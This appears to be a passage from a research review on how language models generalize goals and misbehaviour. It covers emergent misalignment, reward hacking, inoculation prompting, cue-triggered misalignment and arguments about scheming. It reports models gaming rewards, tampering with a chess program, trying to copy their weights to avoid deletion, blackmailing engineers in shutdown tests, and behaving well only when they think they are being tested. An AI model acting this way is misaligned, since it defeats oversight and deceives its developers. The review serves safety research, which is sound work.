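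Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in grid worlds. The models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering the safer behavior the designers wanted. More exploration and larger models did not solve this. But the reward in these tasks was deliberately wrong, so the results are not examples of goal misgeneralization.

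In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always used a key correctly when it needed one to open a door, but a key with no use in the task also influenced its route. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. This agent received its goal in a prompt, whereas the maze agents that collected too many keys had learned to value them from reward.

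*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a conceptual account that fits both cases. Training favors motivations to the extent that they lead to reinforced behavior, but the AI's prior tendencies also affect which motivations it learns. When two goals earn the same reward, only those tendencies can determine which one it learns. The account does not quantify them, whereas the saliency matrix gives numbers for colors and shapes.

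None of these experiments trains a language-model agent on correct rewards that fit two known goals and then varies the seed or the order of training. Nor do any test whether regret-based training would keep such an agent from learning a proxy goal. Such a test would require an adversary that can write new tasks and a good estimate of the best possible reward on each one. That estimate was already the weak point in a maze with three chests.

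## Narrow and broad readings of fine-tuning data

Developers often fine-tune a language model on one kind of task and then use it for many others. The training examples don't determine how far the trained behavior should extend. If every example answers a coding request with insecure code, the data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", and a broad rule, "be harmful". The two rules give the same answers to coding requests but differ on a message such as "I feel bored", where a model following the narrow rule would suggest an ordinary pastime and one following the broad rule would suggest something dangerous. Researchers can therefore test which rule a model learned by asking it questions unrelated to code.

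### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an experiment they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw and gave no warning of it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new requests. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. About 20 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For example, the fine-tuned model suggested that a bored user take expired medication to feel woozy.

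Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The misalignment rate was 20 percent for GPT-4o, about 50 percent for the later GPT-4.1, and close to zero for weaker models. GPT-4o therefore followed neither rule consistently, whereas stable runs in Qin and colleagues' syntax experiments ended near 0 or 100 percent.

Three controls help to identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause this. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become misaligned either. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so they had not simply learned to comply with them. In the third control, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. These models also gave ordinary answers to the unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues infer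 that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its answers. When the user asks for flawed code, the examples fit "give users what they ask for", a rule the model already follows.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences in which numbers with bad associations, such as 666, were common. The model gave misaligned answers most often when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. In a review of later work, Betley and colleagues report that Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found misalignment rates of up to 40 percent after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice.

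Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful answers cover many subjects and serve no single goal. The training feedback also differs, since the CoinRun agents received correct rewards while these fine-tuning sets contained bad answers.

### Why the broad rule can be easier to learn

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that the broad rule is easier to learn than the narrow one, although the narrow rule might seem easier because it changes less of the model's behavior. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that work as finding the broad solution more efficient and more stable. Roughly, an efficient solution fits the data with a small change to the parameters, and a stable one still works after a slight disturbance to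 them. A model that follows the narrow rule has to learn both the harmful behavior and a condition that confines it to code. If every training example is about code, learning the condition does not reduce the training loss.

The model may also have partly learned the broad rule before fine-tuning. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, attribute the effect to features that represent kinds of character. According to Betley and colleagues, training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then activated on questions unrelated to code. Safety training is not the source of the effect, because Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had only been pretrained. However, that model answered every question with code, which made it hard to separate misaligned answers from insecure code.

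Zhang and colleagues looked for a solution that fit the narrow data equally well without the broad harm. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. Lower training loss generally came with more misalignment. On their larger sets of test questions, when one run had a lower loss than another, its alignment score was never more than about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Other training methods might still find a solution that fits the data as well without the broad harm.

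They also found that the model's state before fine-tuning affected which questions it later answered badly. Its initial activations on the test questions accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation in later scores. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and test questions in similar directions, and the shifts were more similar when the two sets of activations had overlapped more beforehand.

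One of their data sets paired chemistry questions from an online forum with the highest-voted answers. Training on these answers also caused broad misalignment, though less than training on the lowest-voted answers. Part of the effect may therefore come from a loss of earlier safety training, rather than from models extending the harm in their examples. Zhang and colleagues consider this loss a possible contributor to emergent misalignment.

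### Predicting which questions go wrong

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict a fine-tuned model's answers from measurements of the original model. They recorded the original model's activation a for each of 822 test prompts and its average activation μ over the training prompts. The distance of a test prompt from the training data is

1 − cos(a, μ),

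where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73. Prompts closer to the training data produced worse answers. The original models showed almost no such pattern, with an average of −0.07.

These correlations overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, and they reported the result from each model's best layer. The correlation was still strongly negative in every combination and held across many layers.

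Format also had a large effect. Training on bad medical advice caused less misalignment when the researchers rewrote the advice as code without changing its content. Across all the models and data sets they tried, using code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment rate. The distance measure would predict this, because the standard test questions look more like requests for advice than requests for code.

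Li and colleagues dispute the idea that different training sets all strengthen one general tendency to be harmful. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of several fine-tuned models and found that the directions were very similar, but those models had all been trained on bad advice. In one model that Li and colleagues tested, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3 percent.

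Their case against the persona explanation is weaker. They prompted the original models to act evil and found that distance from the training data no longer predicted harmfulness (average correlation −0.08). But the correlations for the four models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so at least one model behaved much like a fine-tuned one.

### Harmless hacks and worse conduct

Insecure code and dangerous advice are harmful in themselves. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested whether harmless misconduct also generalizes broadly. They wrote 1,073 dialogues in which a user asks for something minor, such as a poem or an email, and explains how the result will be scored. The assistant gives a poor answer that scores high, such as an email filled with polite phrases when the score depends on them. They filtered out harmful and dishonest answers.

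These data fit at least three rules of increasing breadth: exploit the scoring method on small writing and coding tasks, seek high scores by any means, and behave badly in general. The fine-tuned models went well beyond the first rule. They chose graders who knew less and wrote reward functions that always returned the maximum. In 94 percent of attempts at a chess game, GPT-4.1 tried to tamper with the program. It also sometimes tried to copy its parameters to avoid deletion. It gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, though usually less often than models trained on insecure code.

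When Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 only on the coding hacks, emergent misalignment did not appear; the full range of tasks was necessary. Varied examples may make one general rule simpler than a separate habit for each task, as varied sentences did in the syntax experiments, but that would not explain why insecure code alone was enough to cause emergent misalignment in Betley and colleagues' models.

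In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a broad rule into a Claude model at Anthropic. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving recipes higher scores for containing chocolate. They first trained the model on artificial documents that described all 52 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. For this second stage, they removed demonstrations in which any of the other five could have applied and used a reward that did not depend on those five. The training data therefore fit both "exploit these 47 errors" and "do whatever reward models score highly".

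The model followed the broader rule. It exploited the five held-out errors far more often after this training than before, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. It also exploited new errors that were described only in the prompt. In one test, the prompt included a news article that mentioned that reward models favor code blocks, and the model then put an unnecessary code block in its answer to a question about solar panels.

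The model could not have generalized this way without the documents, which were its only source of information about the five held-out errors. Training on the documents alone did not noticeably increase exploitation, so the tendency to exploit came from the later training. The documents also described all 52 behaviors as errors of reward models, which gave the model a single explanation for the 47 it practiced. Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely include such an explanation, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often models adopt such an objective by accident.

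### Inoculation prompting

In the teaching control, a request for insecure code changed what the model learned from the same answers. Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, then leaves it out when using the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The models then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the models answered in English once that instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the models used capitals less but still often answered in Spanish. In the contests between text features, naming a feature in the prompt made classifiers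 rely on it more, but here the instruction is absent when the model is tested.

With inoculation, every training answer still has both traits, so the data gain no counterexamples. Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by making the trait less surprising. The loss for a response is the negative logarithm of its probability. Suppose a model initially gives Spanish a probability of 1 percent. The loss due to the choice of language is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If an instruction raises the probability to 99 percent, that loss falls to about 0.01, and making the model speak Spanish in general would reduce it very little further.

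To test this explanation, the researchers taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar association between a character called Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect, so the explanation is incomplete.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, reward hacks and even unpopular tastes in art, which are harmless. The models still learned the narrow behavior. For insecure code, an instruction saying that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded instruction that did not mention the error did not work.

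In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on sycophancy, toxic replies, code that passes only the visible tests, and reliance on a surface feature in restaurant reviews. In the training reviews, those that mentioned ambiance all had high ratings and the rest all had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to rate reviews that mention ambiance higher recovered most of the accuracy it had lost by relying on that feature.

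Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions that produced more of the unwanted behavior before training inoculated better. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases, but this measure was not useful for a base model that did not follow instructions. Wording also mattered. In the sycophancy experiment, an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was right became much less effective when the researchers replaced "behave" with "respond".

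### Teaching reasons

Developers also want good behavior to generalize broadly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem Anthropic had found in earlier models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

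Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses lowered the rate on the blackmail test from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3 percent. Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test.

A good response that gives no reasons fits many rules, including "do not blackmail engineers in stories of this kind". If the response also deliberates about other people's interests, that rules out some of the narrower rules, or at least makes them poor predictors of the whole response. The advice data also differ so much from the test that a model could not pass by recognizing the test's format. These experiments used older Claude models and do not separate the effect of stating reasons from the effect of using more varied situations.

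### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that several remedies for emergent misalignment hid some of it. The remedies were mixing harmful examples with harmless ones, training on helpful conversations afterward, and changing the training prompts. The resulting models did well on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers when a question contained a cue from the harmful examples.

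| Model and training data | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | Near 0% | 0.4% |
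| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The cue for the fish recipes was a reference to the sea, such as asking how to make money quickly "in the maritime industry". The cue for the mixtures with insecure code was an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python, and the cue for the teaching data was a note that the answer was for a class. The last row qualifies the result of Betley and colleagues' original control, though GPT-4o showed only 0.3 percent misalignment with the same note.

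The helpful conversations contradict the rule "be harmful everywhere" but fit the rule "be harmful when the prompt resembles a coding task", because every such prompt in the mixture had a harmful answer. The models' harmful behavior was narrow in that it depended on this cue, but when the cue was present it extended to subjects unrelated to code.

Training on helpful conversations afterward worked much better than mixing them in, but a trace of the earlier behavior remained, as early goals did in the maze agents. A surface feature of the data can also make a model look repaired. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in response length between good and bad examples. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned again.

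Inoculation prompts can themselves become cues for the behavior they are meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that normally teaches a model to adopt Hitler's persona when a prompt has a certain format. They used "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the inoculation prompt. In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when the instruction was absent. Restoring the instruction brought the persona back almost every time, compared with 31 percent of the time in models trained without inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought it back in a substantial share of answers. With a different inoculation prompt, far fewer triggers brought the persona back, so the size of this problem is hard to predict.

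Two changes to the training data reduced misaligned answers. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When later given that prompt with other questions, 21.6 percent of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the false training answers, compared with 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training answers lowered the rate from 6.3 to 3.1 percent.

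Both features are common in reinforcement learning, which may be why inoculation has worked better there. Dubiński and colleagues report that, in a study of Anthropic's training by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. In the same study, safety training on conversations removed misalignment from conversational tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

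Skills can be confined to a training format too. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a language model given the same questions with one of two formatting tags. Reinforcement learning with either tag reduced performance with the other to zero. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model to contain several policies, and reinforcement learning then changed which one it used. The experiment shows that this failure is possible, but the researchers caution that natural failures may look different.

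### Whether one account can predict both

Dubiński and colleagues offer an explanation for both broad and narrow generalization. Fine-tuning can reduce the loss by changing the model's behavior in general or only in certain contexts. If all the examples are harmful, a general change improves the fit on every one of them. If most are harmless, a general change worsens the fit on the majority, and a change tied to a cue becomes more useful. This explains the direction of the results in the table, but it does not predict a rate or which cue the model will use.

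Li and colleagues' distance measure comes closer to a prediction, and it fits the finding that cues from the training format make misalignment more common. However, the measure failed when the researchers reworded the eight standard questions or added random tokens to them. Harmfulness changed considerably, but its correlation with distance was between −0.23 and +0.07. A direction they fitted to the activations did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but fitting it required harmfulness scores from the fine-tuned model, so it could not have predicted harmfulness before training.

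Distance between prompts also doesn't account for the content of the training responses. In the blackmail experiments, adding deliberation to the responses made a large difference, and the teaching control used the same code as the harmful version. A fuller account would have to include what the model already associates with a behavior. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well when the model strongly associates the behavior with malice. In their experiments, the Hitler persona returned most often, insecure code caused less misalignment, and false trivia answers caused the least, which fits their ranking of how strongly the model associates each behavior with malice. But they judged the strength of these associations themselves instead of measuring it in the original model, and the three experiments also differed in their training data and tests.

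## Whether findings from syntax predict how learned goals generalize

A researcher can train hundreds of small networks on ambiguous questions, but nobody can afford to train hundreds of frontier agents. It would therefore be useful if syntax experiments could help predict whether an agent will learn the intended goal. The case for using them this way has three premises:

1. Researchers can test a learned goal as a rule that fits the training data.
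2. The factors that determine which rule a network learns in syntax also operate in reward models and agents.
3. A preference measured on one pair of rules predicts the choice between another pair.

If researchers can test goals as rules, they can use the same method as the syntax studies, though they still have to repeat every experiment with goals. If the same factors also affect how models generalize goals, the syntax results suggest which factors to vary. But a developer could learn about a model's goals from how it generalizes grammar only if the preferences measured in syntax also held for goals.

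### Testing goals as rules

An agent's goal and skills together determine what it does in each situation, so training data can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same actions. The CoinRun and maze experiments successfully used training data with this ambiguity, which is good evidence that the method transfers from syntax to goals. Studies of goals need extra controls, because an agent can fail through lost skill and a habit can look like a goal.

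A philosophical objection is that behavior never fully determines a goal. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that eats flies. If the small black dots around the frog are usually flies, snapping at flies and snapping at dots help it survive equally well, so natural selection can't favor one over the other. Fodor used this to attack the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope instead reject the assumption that the frog has one exact inner goal. They hold that goals are a way of describing patterns in behavior, and that training only has to produce the right behavior in situations the system is likely to meet.

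On that view, testing a goal as a rule needs no further defense. The ambiguity still remains, because the situations a system meets can change. The CoinRun agents did well in training but ran past the coin when it was moved. People who think goals are real internal causes of behavior can also use the test, as long as different goals would lead to different behavior in some situation an experimenter can create.

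Belrose and Pope also give a reason to prefer behavioral tests to looking for an objective inside the system. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, the chosen plan might be to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Someone who knew only that the planner minimized a lawsuit score would not have predicted this.

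### Factors in both settings

The table compares five factors that affect the choice of rule in syntax with the nearest findings on rewards or goals.

| Factor | Syntax | Rewards or goals | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data variety | Varied sentences with a clause in the middle favored the hierarchical rule | Varied reward hacks caused broad misalignment and coding hacks alone did not, but insecure code alone did | Partly agree |
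| Random seed | Identical training could produce either rule | Seeds changed the choices of small-maze agents but not of CoinRun agents | Agree in mazes, disagree in CoinRun |
| Training length | Some transformers changed to the hierarchical rule long after fitting the data | The experiments on goals did not look for a late change of this kind | Not compared |
| Objective | Predicting every word favored the hierarchical rule | Minimizing the worst regret favored the intended goal | Agree that it matters, but by different mechanisms |
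| Pretraining | Pretrained models favored the hierarchical rule more than networks trained from scratch | Reward models built on different language models kept different values after identical training | Agree that it matters |

Even where the findings agree, they show only that a factor matters in both settings, not that its effect is desirable in both. Variety in the training data led syntax models to the rule their designers wanted, but it led models trained on reward hacks to misbehave more broadly.

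The two findings on the training objective are only loosely comparable, because language modeling changes what a network has to predict from the same ambiguous sentences, whereas regret-based training works by finding counterexamples. For a closer comparison, researchers could train agents on ambiguous levels to predict what they will see next as well as to choose actions, and then test whether the agents' goals changed.

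The effect of training length would be the easiest gap to fill. In the five-by-five maze, a run ten times as long as the original ones would take less than seven hours. Researchers could test the agent at intervals with new pairs of objects to see whether its goal changes after its reward levels off. If late changes were common, a test partway through training would not reliably predict the final agent's goal.

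### From one pair of rules to another

A model's measured preferences sometimes predict its other choices in the same kind of task. Feature strengths in text classifiers and object rankings in the maze agents each predicted the choice in most held-out pairs.

These predictions work because the features in a held-out pair also appear in other pairs. If models choose language over code and code over hedging, that is a reason to expect them to choose language over hedging. "Move the main auxiliary" and "get the coin" have no feature in common, so a ranking of grammatical rules can't be used to predict whether a model will pursue the coin or the end of the level. Something more general would have to connect them, such as a preference for rules with short descriptions.

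Evidence that models have a general preference for one kind of rule is weak even within syntax. Some recurrent networks favored the hierarchical rule when forming questions but not when inflecting verbs for tense. Reward models were also inconsistent across tests.

No published study seems to have tested the same models on both a pair of grammatical rules and a pair of goals. A study could pretrain 50 models that differ only in their seeds, then fine-tune one copy of each on ambiguous questions and another on a task with two possible goals. The preference would transfer if the models that followed the hierarchical rule most often also pursued the intended goal most often. With 50 models, a correlation above about 0.28 would be statistically significant. The study would also need unambiguous control tasks, because a generally more capable model might do better on both tests without any shared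 preference.

### Differences between grammar and goals

An agent's actions determine what data it trains on, whereas a syntax network sees the same sentences whatever it outputs. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level in 2 percent of levels, and an agent that runs to the end touches one in 20 of those coins. Only one level in 1,000 then gives the agent direct evidence that the coin earns the reward. The agent's behavior can therefore keep its data nearly ambiguous even when the designer has included counterexamples.

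Reinforcement learning agents generate their own training experience, which can also work in the designer's favor. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that many language models probably don't learn some forms of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never try them during reinforcement learning. Researchers can measure how much self-generated experience matters by recording one agent's experience and training a second network on the recording. If both learn the same goal, this difference from syntax may not matter much in that task.

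**The intended goal may not be the more structured rule.** In the syntax experiments, the intended rule also described varied sentences more compactly. That connection is missing in a maze where the goal, a yellow line, could be learned as "yellow" or as "line". With insecure code, the broad rule was easier to learn and much worse. A bias toward compact or general rules can help with grammar but do harm elsewhere. Researchers can measure the bias, but they can't assume it favors the rule the designer intended.

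Training data may favor an unintended goal instead of fitting both goals equally well. If some test cases for a coding task are wrong, a model earns more reward by passing them than by writing correct code. *The behavioral selection model* explains that the intended motivation then fits the reward worse than an unintended one. Syntax experiments in which both rules fit the data perfectly are a poor guide to this case, and those that made one feature more accurate than another are closer to it.

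**The model may lack the intended concept.** An agent can't pursue coins if it can't distinguish them from walls. Unambiguous control tasks can detect this, and the problem is probably smaller for large language models. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith estimates that a concept such as honesty takes up at most about a million parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

Having the concept doesn't ensure that the model's goal refers to it correctly. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother. A model might similarly learn to do what its designers want, what a particular person says, or what the text on a certain computer says. These rules agree until the person changes or someone tampers with the computer. The training data are ambiguous here too, so the same kind of test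 applies.

### Models that recognize training

A model that knows it is in training raises a harder problem, because it can behave the same way under very different goals. A model with a goal its developers would reject may expect them to retrain it if they find out. If so, it has a reason to behave as they intend until it has a good opportunity to act on its own goal. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment, and Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the final properties of the model*.

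Let f(x) be the intended response to input x and g(x) the response that best serves the model's own goal. A schemer follows the rule

h(x) = f(x) if it thinks x is part of training or a test, and g(x) otherwise.

A test can distinguish h from f only on inputs where they differ, and those are exactly the inputs the model does not recognize as a test. Training has the same limitation, because a schemer that wants gold coins and one that wants paperclips both give the intended response and so earn the same reward as a model with the intended goal. This problem does not arise in the syntax experiments, because the networks had no information about being tested.

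Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that developers can safely observe a model only in situations where it could not succeed in acting against them, but need to predict its behavior in situations where it could. If the model is not faking good behavior, they can study how it generalizes from one safe situation to another and base their prediction on the results. If it is faking, it may be distorting the evidence. On this account, developers have to rule out faking before they can use experiments like those on syntax to predict behavior in dangerous situations.

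Some tests could separate motives that look alike in training. *The behavioral selection model* describes one in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for harmful behavior. A model that wants immediate reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then train this tendency away, while a model that wants lasting influence should refuse. But a model with the intended goal could also refuse, and the test works only if the model believes the offer.

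*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* shows how difficult the results can be to interpret. The researchers tested versions of a model related to OpenAI's o3 on prompts that contained an instruction and a conflicting hint about reward. Following the hint meant giving an odd number. A version from late in reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than an earlier version or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when the prompt called this misaligned or warned that a person would review its reasoning. In some cases, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff. It didn't follow the hint when the prompt labeled the number a cost or a loss, so it wasn't just copying any conspicuous suggestion.

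The researcher concluded that nobody can yet tell whether this model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A commenter objected that a coherent schemer would avoid such an obvious hack, because it gives developers a reason to retrain the model. The researcher replied that misbehavior this minor rarely leads to retraining that would remove a hidden goal, so a schemer might take the risk. The disagreement depends partly on what the model expects its developers to do, which cannot be inferred from the number it outputs. The researcher did not think this model was pursuing a long-term plan, because it could not do long tasks.

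Catching a schemer would not necessarily fix it. Hubinger expects tests disguised as real opportunities to expose some early schemers, but thinks further training on those cases will probably teach them to be more careful. Adding counterexamples to the training data has a similar weakness when a model memorizes them rather than learning the intended rule. With a schemer, the exceptions that remain after training would be the cases that matter most.

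Looking inside the model might help. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that a more capable model may be better at faking good behavior during evaluations without being better at keeping the pretense out of its thoughts. Syntax research gives some support to looking for a hidden rule, since researchers found subnetworks for both rules inside a single transformer. But they knew both rules beforehand, whereas developers would not know a schemer's goal.

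### The argument from simplicity

By assumption, a schemer and a model with the intended goal behave alike in training, so inductive bias has to determine which one training produces. Hubinger's simplicity argument has four premises:

- Training is thorough enough that every successful model fully understands what its designers want.
- Successful models have the same knowledge and planning procedure, so they differ in complexity only because of their goals.
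- Training favors models with short descriptions.
- A schemer can have any long-term goal, so its goal can be simpler than the one its designers intended.

It follows that training favors the schemer, and more strongly as the intended goal gets more complex. Hubinger acknowledges that training might also favor faster models, which would count against the schemer because it needs extra computation to work out that it should play along. But Hubinger doubts that this pressure is strong enough to outweigh the schemer's advantage, because the smallest models that fit their training data often generalize badly.

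Carlsmith argues that the schemer's advantage from having a simpler goal may be tiny. Both models already need a concept of what the designers want, so what matters is how many extra parameters it takes to turn a concept into a goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. A schemer might also need extra parameters to reason about when to play along.

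Carlsmith also points out an odd consequence of the argument. If training selected the simplest possible long-term goal, it might produce a model with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, even if hydrogen had played no part in training. Agents in the reinforcement-learning experiments learned much less arbitrary proxy goals, pursuing corners, keys, colors and other things that had been correlated with reward. This counts somewhat against the hydrogen prediction, although those agents could not scheme, so pursuing an unrelated goal would have lowered their reward.

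### The argument from counting goals

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals. Only a narrow range of goals leads directly to the intended behavior, but almost any long-term goal could lead a schemer to behave well in training. If there are more possible schemers than other models that do well in training, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith presents this argument but does not fully accept it, because training may not treat every model as equally likely. Similarly, a person who loves Mexican food may still eat at a Mexican restaurant in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Even if schemers outnumbered the alternatives by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, 100 training steps could offset the difference if each step halved the remaining possibilities. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, in which the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility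 unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it.

Belrose and Pope reject both versions. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. One network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit those 992 answers is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

because there are 19,999 possible sums for each remaining problem. Almost all of these functions are wrong on most new problems, but the network generalized anyway. Networks are able to represent bad solutions, since other researchers found some by deliberately rewarding errors on new examples. Ordinary training just doesn't usually end there.

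Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favor one. Its results depend on how the possibilities are divided up. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is one third if its endpoints are picked at random, one half if its midpoint is picked at random along a random radius, and one quarter if its midpoint is picked at random from the whole circle. The essay still allows that counting provides some evidence, but less when the count has little to do with how training works.

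Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had made a basic mathematical mistake by counting functions instead of the programs or parameter settings that produce them. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long. A general rule that needs 100 bits leaves 900 bits free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs implement it. A memorized table that needs 900 bits leaves only 100 free, so the general rule has 2⁸⁰⁰ times as many programs. With this way of counting, the argument correctly predicts that networks generalize.

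A similar calculation shows what the dispute about schemers depends on. Suppose the designers' goal takes k bits to specify, and a schemer can fill those bits in any way but needs m extra bits of machinery for scheming. If all programs of the same length are equally likely, the odds in favor of a schemer are

2^(k − m).

If k is 50, schemers are about a million times as likely when m is 30 and about a millionth as likely when m is 70. Hubinger's argument effectively sets m to zero, because it assumes that the extra reasoning requires more computation but not a longer description. Carlsmith questions that assumption and suggests that k may be small. Nobody has measured either number, and real training may not make all programs of the same length equally likely.

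### Which premises the experiments test

The CoinRun results are evidence against the simplest form of the counting argument. As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out, countless strange rules fit a training set in which a few coins are out of place, but agents trained on such a set mostly learned to get the coin. Another commenter replies that the point doesn't apply to a model capable of scheming, for which almost any goal is compatible with good behavior in training. The CoinRun agents couldn't scheme, so the experiment can't settle whether the counting argument holds for models that can.

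Experiments with ambiguous data also count against Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want". Many networks learned linear rules, many reward models failed to follow instructions, and agents ran past coins. The addition example shows that training can favor a general rule over arbitrary answers, but not which of two general rules it will favor, which is usually the question when a designer's goal competes with a proxy.

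Belrose and Pope give a more specific reason to doubt scheming. They argue that networks favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody was watching. The fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers only after a particular cue show that language models can learn such sharp changes. But their training data contained the cue, so they did not have to work out when misbehavior was safe.

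The evidence on simplicity is mixed. Networks often favor simple rules, but the experiments measured simplicity in different ways, and none measured the description length of a long-term goal. Hubinger's argument also assumes that similar training runs end with the same simple solution, a view Hubinger leaned slightly toward in 2022. However, syntax models trained on identical data often learned opposite rules, and early goals persisted in the maze agents.

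Hubinger makes a separate argument for cases where the path of training matters. In this argument, a model first learns rough proxy goals, then learns enough about training to see how the developers will judge it. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal would then immediately improve the model's performance, because it would have a reason to do whatever the developers reward. The maze experiments support the idea that early proxies can last, but they do not test whether training would make those proxies long-term, and their agents could not reason about training.

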